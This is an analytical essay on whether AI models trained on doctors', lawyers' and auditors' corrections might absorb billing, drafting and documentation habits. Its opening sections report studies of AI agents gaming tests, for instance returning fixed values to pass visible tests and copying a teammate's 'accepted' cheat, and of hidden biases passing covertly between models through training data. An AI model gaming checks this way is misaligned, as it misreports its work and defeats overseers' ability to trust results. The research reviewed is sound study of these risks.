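A model might carry a habit learned from one kind of document into others. If it learned to stress severity in billing notes, it might do the same in letters to patients. Nobody appears to have tested this for incentive-driven text, but several experiments have tested whether cheating and arbitrary preferences spread in this way.

Some cheating does transfer to new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on the number puzzle also cheated on ordinary programming problems, for instance by returning fixed values that satisfied the visible tests. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained models on examples of gaming low-stakes tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained on such examples went on to game new tasks in new environments, and in some cases misbehaved more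 broadly.

These examples showed outright gaming, and the gaming may be what generalised. When a doctor changes "heart failure" to a more specific and better-paid diagnosis, the new diagnosis is true and the edit looks like good practice. The edit therefore gives a model trained on it little evidence that cheating is acceptable. A tendency to over-document seems more likely to generalise than dishonesty, though this is a guess.

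Preferences can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated text. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers, without the instruction, often came to prefer owls too. This effect, called subliminal learning, depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on to the model. Adapters are a standard way to save money on training.

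The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, although weaker transfer also occurs between different models. For clinical notes, this matters mainly where one model writes training text for another. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 simulate doctors' edits for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, so the teacher and students in their experiment did not share a base model.

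In a variant that more closely resembles expert feedback, the developer only selects pairs from an existing set of preferences, favouring those that fit a hidden bias. Feng and colleagues found that DPO training on the selected pairs can pass on the bias, and that a higher β, which holds the student closer to its starting point, made the transfer stronger. In the earlier calculation for training a model against the scorer, a higher β instead limited the rise in severity. Staying close to the original model therefore does not reliably protect against every kind of bias. However, Feng and colleagues used a model's probabilities to select the pairs, and no one has shown that doctors' choices carry hidden biases in this way.

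Filtering may not help either. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) discusses a related effect in which a bias passes through ordinary answers even after filters have removed every explicit reference to it. No data defence that earlier researchers tried reliably removed or detected the bias. Jürß and Liò could often identify its topic by comparing the answers with clean ones, but their method worked much better when they knew which model had written the answers.

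### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also spread among AI agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

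The acceptance label had a large effect. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code still cheated. Agents also cheated without seeing an example. Among single agents told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

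There were clear limits:

- Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.
- Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%).
- In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.
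- Warnings from honest agents worked well before the system had accepted a cheat and much less well afterwards.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and no agent had a professional incentive. In medicine, an AI agent drafting today's note may similarly read last year's notes in the same chart. Doctors signed those notes and insurers probably paid for the visits, and those signatures and payments could work like the "accepted" label. If so, an agent could pick up old billing habits from the chart even if its developer had kept them out of the training data.

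## AI scribes and the rise in medical billing

If AI scribes pick up billing habits from old charts or from doctors' edits, the clinics that use them should send larger bills. Several studies have found larger bills, but many other things could lead doctors to bill more after they get a scribe. Most of the organisations publishing the figures also have money at stake, because they pay medical bills, collect them or sell services to those who do.

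### A comparison within one health system

The best-controlled study found a small rise in billing. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. UCSF offered its physicians two commercial scribes, and 698 adopted one. The researchers measured how each adopter's billing changed and subtracted the change among physicians without a scribe over the same weeks. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of stable differences between physicians, such as specialty, and of anything that affects everyone at once, such as a new price list.

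| Outcome | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relative value units per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Relative value units per physician per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per physician per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Share of claims with a denial | no difference | |

Holmgren and colleagues value the weekly gain at $3,044 a year per physician at 2025 Medicare prices. That is about $32 per unit, so the extra 0.04 units per visit are worth about $1.30.

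Most of the weekly gain probably came from seeing more patients. The study's totals imply that an average physician had between seven and ten visits a week (many academic doctors see patients only part of the time). At ten visits, an extra 0.04 units per visit adds up to 0.4 of the 1.81-unit weekly gain. Even at 20 visits, the per-visit increase would explain less than half of it.

Physicians chose whether and when to start using the scribe, so a doctor who signed up just as her practice was growing would make it look more lucrative than it is. The researchers work for the institution that collects the revenue, but they don't overstate the result. They call for further research on whether the extra units reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

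The steady denial rate does little to settle that, because insurers review claims by checking whether the note supports the bill. A scribe that writes more supporting text would help both inflated and accurate claims pass.

### Larger figures with weaker comparisons

*Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) collects some larger estimates. Riverside Health in Virginia reported 11% more work units and 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit, in an analysis published by its scribe vendor, Abridge. At Texas Oncology, documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

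Trilliant Health, which sells data analysis to the health industry, looked at six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. Its paper, *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, measures the share of office visits billed at levels 4 and 5, the top two. Between 2018 and 2024, that share rose in every system, by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and about 14 to 20 points for new ones. By 2024, one system billed 80% of its new-patient visits at those levels.

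The analysis had no comparison group, and its six-year period includes the 2021 billing reform, which by itself moved visits to higher levels. Most of that period came before AI scribes were common. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% in physician offices generally between 2018 and 2023. That rise is close to the smallest among the six systems, so much of their increase might have happened without the scribes.

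Trilliant Health argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require some conspiracy between vendors or between doctors in unrelated systems. That may be right about fraud, but milder forms of upcoding need no conspiracy. Doctors who have never met can gradually start billing at higher levels if the same payment rules pay them all more for doing so.

### The insurers' estimates

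The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association represents insurers, who pay these bills. Its main published analysis covers hospital stays. Insurers usually pay a set price for a stay based on its diagnosis-related group, and a secondary diagnosis such as anaemia can move the stay into a more expensive tier.

In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) studied claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for the association's data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the researchers attribute about a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% elsewhere.

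Their main example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. If more mothers were losing dangerous amounts of blood, transfusions should have risen too.

| Hospitals | Anaemia coded, spring 2022 | Anaemia coded, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coding grew by 30% or more | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

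Wennberg and colleagues estimate that this one code added $22 million in spending. The gap between diagnosis and treatment is striking, but the hospitals with rapid growth had started at about half the rate of the others. If they had been missing cases, catching up to the others' 8.2% would explain about half of their rise. The rest took them well past the other hospitals, which is harder to explain that way. Transfusion is also an imprecise check on the diagnoses, since doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron.

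An audit provides stronger evidence of upcoding. One Blue Cross insurer reviewed maternity cases at a hospital system whose use of the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. The system was one of the largest outliers in the country, so the figure is not representative of hospitals in general. CDC's guidelines let coders code a condition on the doctor's word, so the hospital's coders may have followed the rules even where the diagnosis was doubtful.

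The link to AI is much weaker than the evidence of aggressive coding. Wennberg and colleagues did not measure which hospitals used which tools, and relied on the fact that coding rose while hospitals were adopting them. The timing also fits poorly, because more than half of the rise in complex stays in the fastest-growing hospitals had happened by the last quarter of 2023, and the researchers treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption. They also cite evidence that human coders were already moving stays into higher tiers between 2012 and 2019.

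In a press release on this research, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association extended the estimate to the whole country, giving roughly $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. In a second study, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, published in September, Niasse (2026) reported that more intensive inpatient billing had cost Blue Cross companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for instance, recorded partial blockages rose by 55% and recorded acid build-up by 33% between early 2023 and late 2025, without a matching rise in treatment. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total comes to less than $5 per person a year.

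The $942 million measures a rise in coding, and the association has not established how much of it AI caused. Luke Chalker, the association's head of data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools appear to be playing a role, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). His colleague Razia Hashmi said some of the increase may be correct coding but thought upcoding more likely, according to *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026). *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports a PwC survey in which nearly 70% of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends inflating costs.

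### Payment and the choice of tools

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) evaluates health technology and neither pays claims nor sells software. Its director, Caroline Pearson, also heads the Peterson Center on Healthcare, according to KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026). The centre is a philanthropy that wants to make care more affordable, so the institute has a point of view, though no revenue at stake.

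*PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) describes PHTI's October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, as mostly a plan for changing how the US assesses and pays for medical AI. According to *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026), PHTI found that AI had spread fastest where it fitted payment by the visit or service, mainly in billing and claims. Tools that could improve treatment have spread more slowly, partly because nobody has a good way to pay for them. Pearson said that administrative tools "can make money for the entities that adopt them".

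The institute also became more definite about costs. In the title of a 2025 report that Dai and colleagues cite, it called the financial impact of AI scribes unclear. In its 2026 report, the institute blames scribes and billing tools for raising costs, and one health system it describes gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month, according to Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*. That is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because Holmgren and colleagues priced their units at Medicare rates and private insurers often pay more.

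Mehmet Oz, who runs the Medicare agency, also expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). He thinks later savings will make this worthwhile.

### Fewer depression codes

Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, found fewer depression diagnoses among patients seen with a scribe, which is not what we would expect if scribes simply inflated diagnoses of every kind. They compared 20,302 annual check-ups at two Massachusetts health systems in four equal groups, matched on age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnoses.

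| Group | Average note length (characters) | Visits with a depression code |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 13,629 | 9% |
| Human scribe | 16,252 | 12% |
| No scribe, same period | 7,932 | 12% |
| No scribe, previous year | 7,489 | 11% |

The notes written with AI contained more evidence of psychiatric symptoms, as scored by GPT-4o, but fewer of those visits ended with a depression code. The groups had the same average score on a depression questionnaire. Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, as autopilot can make pilots.

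The matching was imperfect. In the AI group, 17% of patients had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 19% to 20% in the other groups. An earlier diagnosis was by far the strongest predictor of the outcome. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found that the odds of a visit leading to a depression code, an antidepressant or a psychiatric referral were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without one in the same period. They had no data on individual clinicians, so early adopters may have been doctors who diagnose depression less often.

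The result is still evidence against the idea that more text automatically leads to more billing. It is less surprising if payment influences doctors' decisions, though, because the price of an annual check-up doesn't depend on its complexity, so a doctor had less to gain from adding a diagnosis than at an ordinary visit.

### Missing illness or upcoding

Hospitals and vendors reply that the tools record work and illness that busy doctors used to leave out. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that vendors say their products correct years of under-documentation. Dai and colleagues, who have no obvious stake in the dispute, agree that doctors often under-document by omitting long-standing conditions, understating how hard a decision was, or skipping the detail that coding rules require.

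The American Hospital Association, whose members collect the payments, adds that patients have become sicker. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population and the movement of easier cases out of hospitals, and reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are, rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate that index from the diagnosis-related groups they bill. More aggressive coding would raise it even if patients' health had not changed, so the index cannot show which explanation is right.

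The association has a better point about the insurers who are complaining. MedPAC reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, which receive higher payments for sicker members. Some of the insurers that accuse hospitals of exaggerating illness have also told investors that their own members are getting sicker.

Claims data will not resolve the dispute, but other evidence could. For anaemia, a researcher could check the mothers' haemoglobin results to see how many newly coded cases meet a fixed threshold. For conditions without a decisive test, following the patients would help. If hospitals had been overlooking real cases, the newly coded patients should need about as much later care as patients who would have received the code before. If hospitals had loosened their criteria for the code, these patients' later care should be closer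 to that of patients without it.

A tool that makes records more accurate should also remove some unsupported diagnoses and lower some bills. If a tool finds only things to add, mostly ones that raise the bill, it has a purpose other than accuracy.

Comparing recordings with signed notes would show whether a doctor discussed a condition at all. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office that serves Congress, warns that some tools may not store the recordings or transcripts, which limits such checks. GAO considers the tools' overall effect on health spending uncertain.

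Even good evidence that the added diagnoses are accurate would not show that they matter to patients' care. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of them are legitimate but that some "clinically just don't really matter", according to Bot Mutiny. For example, a slightly abnormal blood result can support a true diagnosis that changes the price but not the care. An auditor would accept that diagnosis, and so would the grounded filter that Jeong and colleagues used on clinicians' edits.

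### Automatic downcoding

Insurers have begun to cut payments without waiting for this evidence. One method is downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower level than the provider billed. Cigna announced that from October 2025 it would automatically reduce many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, and Dai and colleagues describe similar reviews at Aetna Better Health. The UCSF data end six months before Cigna's policy began, so they don't measure how much of the extra revenue would remain under it.

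The AHA complains that such programmes often cut payment without anyone reading the note, and that insurers often reverse the cuts when hospitals appeal. If so, a doctor may keep the software from flagging a claim by listing more diagnoses on it, and a fuller explanation in the note may win the appeal if the payment is still cut.

Both give clinicians a new reason to edit. Suppose a level 4 visit pays $40 more than a level 3 visit, an insurer cuts half of a doctor's level 4 claims to level 3, and one extra sentence about the difficulty of the decision would halve that risk. The sentence would be worth $10 a visit, several times the $1.30 from UCSF. The $40 is the top of an illustrative range from Trilliant Health, and the other assumptions are invented. If the sentence isn't useful to the next doctor, adding it is an incentive-driven correction, although the doctor may only be trying to get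 paid properly for work already done.

Some doctors will instead bill level 3 to avoid the argument, which lowers the bill but leaves the note as long as before.

Insurers can also lower their rates for everyone, and Medicare already reduces payments to private plans to offset intensive coding. Dai and colleagues point out that clinics without scribes would then lose money because of other clinics' coding. That gives them a reason to buy a scribe, preferably one that documents in the way insurers reward.

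A developer who collects edits in 2026 therefore collects doctors' reactions to downcoding as well as to the older billing rules.

### Six routes to a higher bill

None of the billing studies was designed to test whether models learn from corrections. An AI scribe can lead to a higher bill in at least six ways, and several may occur in the same clinic.

- Fuller capture. The scribe records a problem that the doctor discussed but would not have had time to type.
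- Coding features. Developers build tools that look for billable diagnoses. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* describes software that reads clinical notes and suggests further codes to the doctor or coder. One vendor advertises a fivefold return on day one, according to Wennberg and colleagues.
- Clinicians' edits. The doctor adds the severity or the rejected treatment that an insurer wants to see, as some of the clinicians at Irvine said they did.
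- Learning from those edits. The developer trains the next version on signed notes, and the model starts to add such details itself.
- More visits. Doctors who spend less time typing see more patients.
- Selective adoption. Doctors or hospitals that were already about to bill more are the ones that take up the tool.

Hospitals' purchasing can have much the same effect as training. If hospitals renew contracts with the vendors whose products raise revenue most, the products that survive will be good at raising revenue, even if no developer trained a model on edits. This works like picking the best of 16 drafts, but more slowly and with hospitals doing the scoring.

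For one physician, the weekly change in billing is roughly

extra visits × value of a visit + usual visits × change in value per visit

More visits account for the first term. Capture, coding features, edits and learning affect the second, and selective adoption can affect either. The UCSF comparison gives a single figure for the second term, 0.04 units, but doesn't show how much each factor contributes to it.

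Two clinics could show the same rise in billing for different reasons. One might use a scribe whose model has never changed, with an add-on that prompts doctors for billable diagnoses. The other might have no add-on but use a model that its vendor retrains on signed notes every few months. Their claims would look alike because a claim lists codes and prices but doesn't record how the note was written.

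The timing of the increase looks like more promising evidence, though it has other possible explanations. If the model learns from doctors' edits, the gains should grow as the vendor retrains it. Holmgren and colleagues did find that billing rose over time after adoption. It could also have risen because doctors got used to the tool, filled the hours it freed and accepted more of its suggestions, or because vendors updated their coding features. The later estimates are also less certain, because fewer physicians had used a scribe for that long.

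The effect of learning could be larger than 0.04 units, because that figure is a net change. If scribes also cause doctors to code some conditions less often, as may have happened with depression in Massachusetts, the drop would offset some of the increase from a learned habit of adding severity. A model might also learn to add severity detail without changing the bill, for example by adding three sentences to the note for a visit that already qualified for level 4.

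Researchers at the University of Minnesota are conducting a larger study, due in December 2026, that uses Medicare claims to compare clinicians across the country before and after their health systems adopted scribes (McDill 2026, *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*). The NIHCM Foundation, which has ties to health insurers, is funding it. The study should separate the effect of more visits from that of more intensive coding, which would resolve much of the argument about spending. To isolate the effect of learning from corrections, researchers would also need the vendors' records of which edits went into each version of the model.

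## Lawyers' corrections of contracts and legal advice

Clients usually pay lawyers by the hour or a fixed fee, and no billing code links the price to particular words in a contract. The incentives behind a lawyer's corrections are therefore less closely tied to specific wording than those behind a doctor's, and harder to trace. But lawyers also write for people other than the client, including a future judge and, if the deal goes badly, any lawyer the client hires to sue the original lawyer.

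### Why lawyers add more than they delete

A client who loses money because a lawyer left out a clause can blame the lawyer. Clients rarely have reason to complain about a clause that never matters, since it only makes the contract slightly longer. A cautious lawyer will therefore add clauses that may never matter, much as doctors add defensive documentation.

The evidence for this asymmetry is thin. The *2024 Annual Claims Report* (2024) from LMICK, a malpractice insurer in Kentucky, lists drafting errors as 0% of the insurer's claims in each of three years. In the American Bar Association figures it includes for comparison, the share is 5.26%. Neither figure separates missing clauses from needless ones.

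Hourly billing also favours longer documents, because a lawyer can charge for writing, checking and negotiating each extra paragraph. Some clients can resist this. *In Defense of the Billable Hour* points out that in-house lawyers often come from law firms, know how firms can abuse hourly billing, and have leverage if they hire the same firm repeatedly. A small business that needs one contract every few years has none of these advantages.

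Lawyers may also prefer a clause that has survived in court to a clearer one that no judge has seen. In a 1916 speech quoted in *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, the New York lawyer Paul Cravath said it would take a courageous man to reject an established provision merely because he could not think when it would be useful. But familiarity may matter more than the court record. *The Form Knows Best* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, 2025) draws on more than 170 interviews with senior transactional lawyers and finds that they rarely consult case law. In *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else*, Ken Adams, who has a stake because he sells contract templates, blames copying and thinks drafters are nervous about removing text they don't understand.

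Standard wording often serves the client, though. Investors can trade a bond quickly if they already know its terms. *The Form Knows Best (Does it Really?)* (Credit Slips, 2025) quotes a London lawyer who compared bonds to Mars Bars, which are mass-produced, "barely edible", and exactly what everyone expects. Hoffman argues that when full standardisation costs too much and small variations do not affect the price, negotiators may do best by starting from earlier deals. Hill, in *Why Contracts Are Written in "Legalese"*, calls the usual result serviceable, if arguably second-best.

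That defence is stronger for standard terms than for convoluted prose. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports an experiment in which 105 US attorneys understood plain-English contract excerpts better than traditional ones, preferred them, and rated them equally enforceable. But the attorneys could not be sued over these excerpts, so their ratings may not predict how they would edit a client's contract.

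### A clause its drafters could not explain

The best-documented case of lawyers keeping questionable wording concerns government bonds. Nearly all modern government bonds contain a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "in equal step"), in which the government promises that the bonds will rank equally with its other unsecured foreign debt. In company debt, equal ranking has a clear meaning. If a bankrupt company owes two equally ranked lenders $60 and $40 but has only $50 left, they receive $30 and $20. But no court can liquidate a country, so it was unclear what the clause added to government bonds.

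In 1996 Peru agreed with many of its creditors to restructure its debt. Elliott Associates, a fund that had bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount, refused to take part. In September 2000 it asked a court in Brussels to block Peru's payments to the other creditors, which were about to pass through a clearing house there. Elliott argued that because its debt ranked equally with theirs, Peru could not pay them without paying Elliott its proportional share. The judge, who heard only Elliott's side, granted the order. Peru settled to avoid defaulting on the restructured debt, and Elliott made a large profit.

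Most lawyers in the field thought the judge had misread the clause, and they could have ruled out that reading by adding a sentence to new bonds. But Gulati and Scott (2012), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, found that in more than 90% of later contracts nobody tried to clarify the clause.

For *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010) interviewed over 200 lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris about the pari passu clause. They compared the answers with theories of why standard terms persist and with the contracts themselves. About two dozen of the most senior lawyers mostly told stories about where the clause came from. Many said it stopped governments from reserving customs duties or other revenue for favoured lenders. Others said lawyers had copied it from corporate bonds by mistake in the late 1980s. A couple thought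 small banks had demanded it as protection against future losses, in which case Elliott's reading might have been right.

The researchers checked these stories against more than 1,300 bond documents from 1823 to 2010 and found that none of the stories fully explained the clause. The dates did not fit the copying story, because over 80% of the unsecured bonds from 1960 to 1980 in their sample already had the clause.

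Gulati and Scott mainly blame the business model of large law firms, which depend on doing many deals. One lawyer said the firm's software let a junior associate produce a bond contract in three and a half minutes. In a review for Jotwell (2013), Richard Moorhead notes that the lawyers said hourly billing and client pressure left them no incentive to research a replacement. Hourly billing evidently rewards work that clients will pay for, which may not include repairing a form. A mid-level associate admitted not understanding "most of what we mark up and send round". Such a lawyer's explanation of an edit would reveal little about its purpose.

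### When the copying ended

In December 2011, a federal court in New York ruled against Argentina in a similar case over the clause, and an appeals court later upheld the decision. *Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) followed 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. Only three of the governments changed the clause's core wording before October 2014.

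Market participants gave four main reasons for waiting:

- Investors might penalise the first government to depart from the standard.
- A higher court might correct the ruling.
- New wording might cast doubt on older bonds that still had the old clause.
- The officials and bankers who arrange a routine bond will probably have moved on by the time the government defaults.

The first three reasons concern the client's interests, and a lawyer with no fee or reputation at stake could give them too. So incentives only partly explain the copying. Moorhead adds that some lawyers may have ignored the Brussels ruling because they thought it was wrong, and that the copying involved one clause in one type of contract.

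In October 2014 lawyers and officials discussed reform at three meetings, and many governments then began to change the clause. The oldest and simplest version rose from 22.6% of offerings in 2011 to 69.4% in 2016. Two of the researchers had organised one of those meetings to study why nothing was changing, and may have helped end the delay.

Before the reform, the clause existed in several versions. Some added the word "payment", which made Elliott's reading more plausible, and others made the promise subject to local law, which gave the government more protection. Choi and colleagues concluded that this variation was closer to random mutation, whereas Weidemaier and colleagues had taken it as a sign that lawyers were tailoring the clause. If governments had chosen their versions deliberately, those with the most protective wording should have kept it, but in 12 cases they dropped it. So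 when a model is trained on contracts, a difference between two expert-written clauses may not reflect any difference in what the parties wanted.

### Standard wording in today's models

Language models can already identify much of this standard wording before a lawyer corrects them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and asked six models to pick it out from several options. The models chose correctly 87% of the time, and 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the default.

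A model can predict what lawyers write without drafting well. After the Brussels ruling, a model that predicted an unclarified *pari passu* clause would have been right more than nine times in ten. If it had always written the most likely text, it would never have produced the clarification that lawyers eventually decided they needed.

### A marked-up liability clause

Lawyers' corrections could counteract such habits or reinforce them. In an invented example, a small manufacturer plans to rent stock-control software for $5,000 a month. An AI tool drafts this limit on liability:

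> Neither party's total liability under this agreement will exceed the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim.

The manufacturer's lawyer changes it to:

> Neither party's total liability arising out of or in connection with this agreement, whether in contract, tort or otherwise, will exceed the greater of $60,000 and the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim. This limit does not apply to a breach of the data security clause. For the avoidance of doubt, a party may recover losses below this limit.

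The tool also drafted a cover note that called the limit "enough for a contract of this size". The lawyer changed this to "a commercial decision for you".

| Change | Effect on the manufacturer | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum limit of $60,000 | If the software fails after two payments, the limit is $60,000 instead of $10,000 | The client |
| Exception for data security | The contract no longer caps a claim for a $400,000 data leak | The client |
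| "Arising out of ... tort or otherwise" | The limit covers more types of claim, including the manufacturer's own | Probably the supplier |
| "For the avoidance of doubt ..." | None, since the limit already implies it | The lawyer, if anyone |
| Cover note | The client gets no opinion on whether the limit is high enough | The lawyer, unless she cannot judge |

The broader "tort or otherwise" wording is standard, and the lawyer may have added it because its absence looked like a mistake. But a software customer is more likely to sue than to be sued, so the wording may well hurt her client. The cover note is as ambiguous as a doctor's "likely". She may be avoiding blame, or she may not know how much a week without stock records would cost the manufacturer.

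If the draft and the markup become a preference pair, one label covers every change, so training would make both the valuable exception for data security and the redundant last sentence more likely. A developer could distinguish some of the changes by working out what each would cost or save the client in a few plausible disputes, as the table does, but this would not establish the motive behind the cover note.

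Unlike medical notes, contracts are negotiated with the other side's lawyer. In a first markup, a lawyer may ask for more than they expect to get, so a model trained on it could learn to make opening bids. The signed contract, however, includes concessions. If the supplier's lawyer had struck out the data security exception, a training pair made from the draft and the signed contract would omit the change that helped the manufacturer most.

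Unedited text is also an unreliable sign of approval. The deal lawyer Glenn West, replying to Chowdhury and colleagues, explained that negotiators in mergers and acquisitions often have to keep their comments on a form to a minimum. A lawyer may leave a bad clause alone because she would rather argue about the price.

### How legal AI projects obtain feedback

AI systems draw on lawyers' ratings as well as their edits. *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for contract drafting, contains legal experts' ratings of how well existing clauses, including limitation of liability clauses, meet a drafting request. Such ratings can help a tool find good precedents, but lawyers may favour longer clauses out of habit, as doctors can when they rate notes.

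Other projects create their own training material. *LegalDrill* (2026) trains small models for legal reasoning on synthetic preference pairs. Training on 1,000 to 2,000 examples usually gave the best results. If a similar number were enough for drafting, a single large firm could supply the examples, and the model would learn that firm's habits.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a model for Japanese law that was trained partly on planted contract problems instead of lawyers' edits. The developers took 322 sound clauses from government model contracts and added one of 26 one-sided problems to each, such as unlimited liability for one party, so they knew what the model should find. This removes any doubt about why an expert made a correction, although the officials who wrote the model contracts had drafting habits too. The method has not yet been shown to work as training. In one run, the model's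 contract review score stayed at 0.242, while Claude Opus, which also did the grading, covered 0.478 of the required points.

No published study appears to have measured how often professional incentives drive lawyers' corrections of AI output. The *pari passu* research shows that lawyers can reproduce wording they cannot explain, but they were copying one another's contracts, not correcting a model. The claim that such habits enter legal AI through lawyers' feedback is an inference.

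### Fees for AI-assisted work

Professional guidance on fees could change how much lawyers edit. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they spend, including time spent checking an AI draft. It adds that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. The Supreme Court of Virginia's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 (2025) is more permissive, holding that charging the same non-hourly fee is not in itself unreasonable because the lawyer's skill and the value of the result count as well as time.

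Lawyers remain fully responsible for work that AI helped to produce, a point that the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) repeats from the ABA's opinion. So they have a reason to check drafts however they charge, but the type of fee affects how much they earn from checking. At $400 an hour, a lawyer who spends two hours revising an AI draft earns $800, while one who approves it after 15 minutes earns $100. With a fixed fee of $800, both earn the same, and the faster one can start on another client's work sooner.

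When AI does the drafting, lawyers who bill by the hour have an incentive to edit heavily, while those who charge a fixed fee have an incentive to approve quickly. Two equally skilled lawyers could therefore edit the same draft very differently, and a developer who did not know how they were billing might mistake the difference for a disagreement about the law.

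## Auditors' corrections and the pressure of inspection

A company pays its auditor to check its accounts on behalf of investors, but the company may not want the most careful answer. A lawyer and a paying client, by contrast, usually want the same thing from a contract.

Investors see only the auditor's report. Auditors document the work behind it in the audit file, a collection of workpapers recording what they did, what evidence they examined and what they concluded. To check a sale, for instance, an auditor may trace it to the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping confirmation, then note each document in a spreadsheet. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this work using six fictional audits, with an average of 179 files each.

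The partner in charge relies on the file when deciding whether to sign the report, and next year's team starts from it. Inspectors may read it later, and lawyers may too if the company collapses.

### Pressure on the figures and on the file

Companies hire, pay and can fire their auditors, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. That gives auditors a reason to be lenient. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) reviews experiments in which client pressure reduced the corrections auditors proposed, and pay tied to keeping clients reduced the corrections partners required. However, auditors who felt the most intense pressure proposed larger corrections.

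In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of audits and publishes the results. Its most serious finding is that a firm signed its report without enough evidence. Inspectors arrive after the audit is over, so they depend largely on the file and the team's answers. If an auditor checked something but did not write it down, an inspector has little reason to believe the check was done. Like lawyers, auditors therefore risk more by leaving something out than by adding too much.

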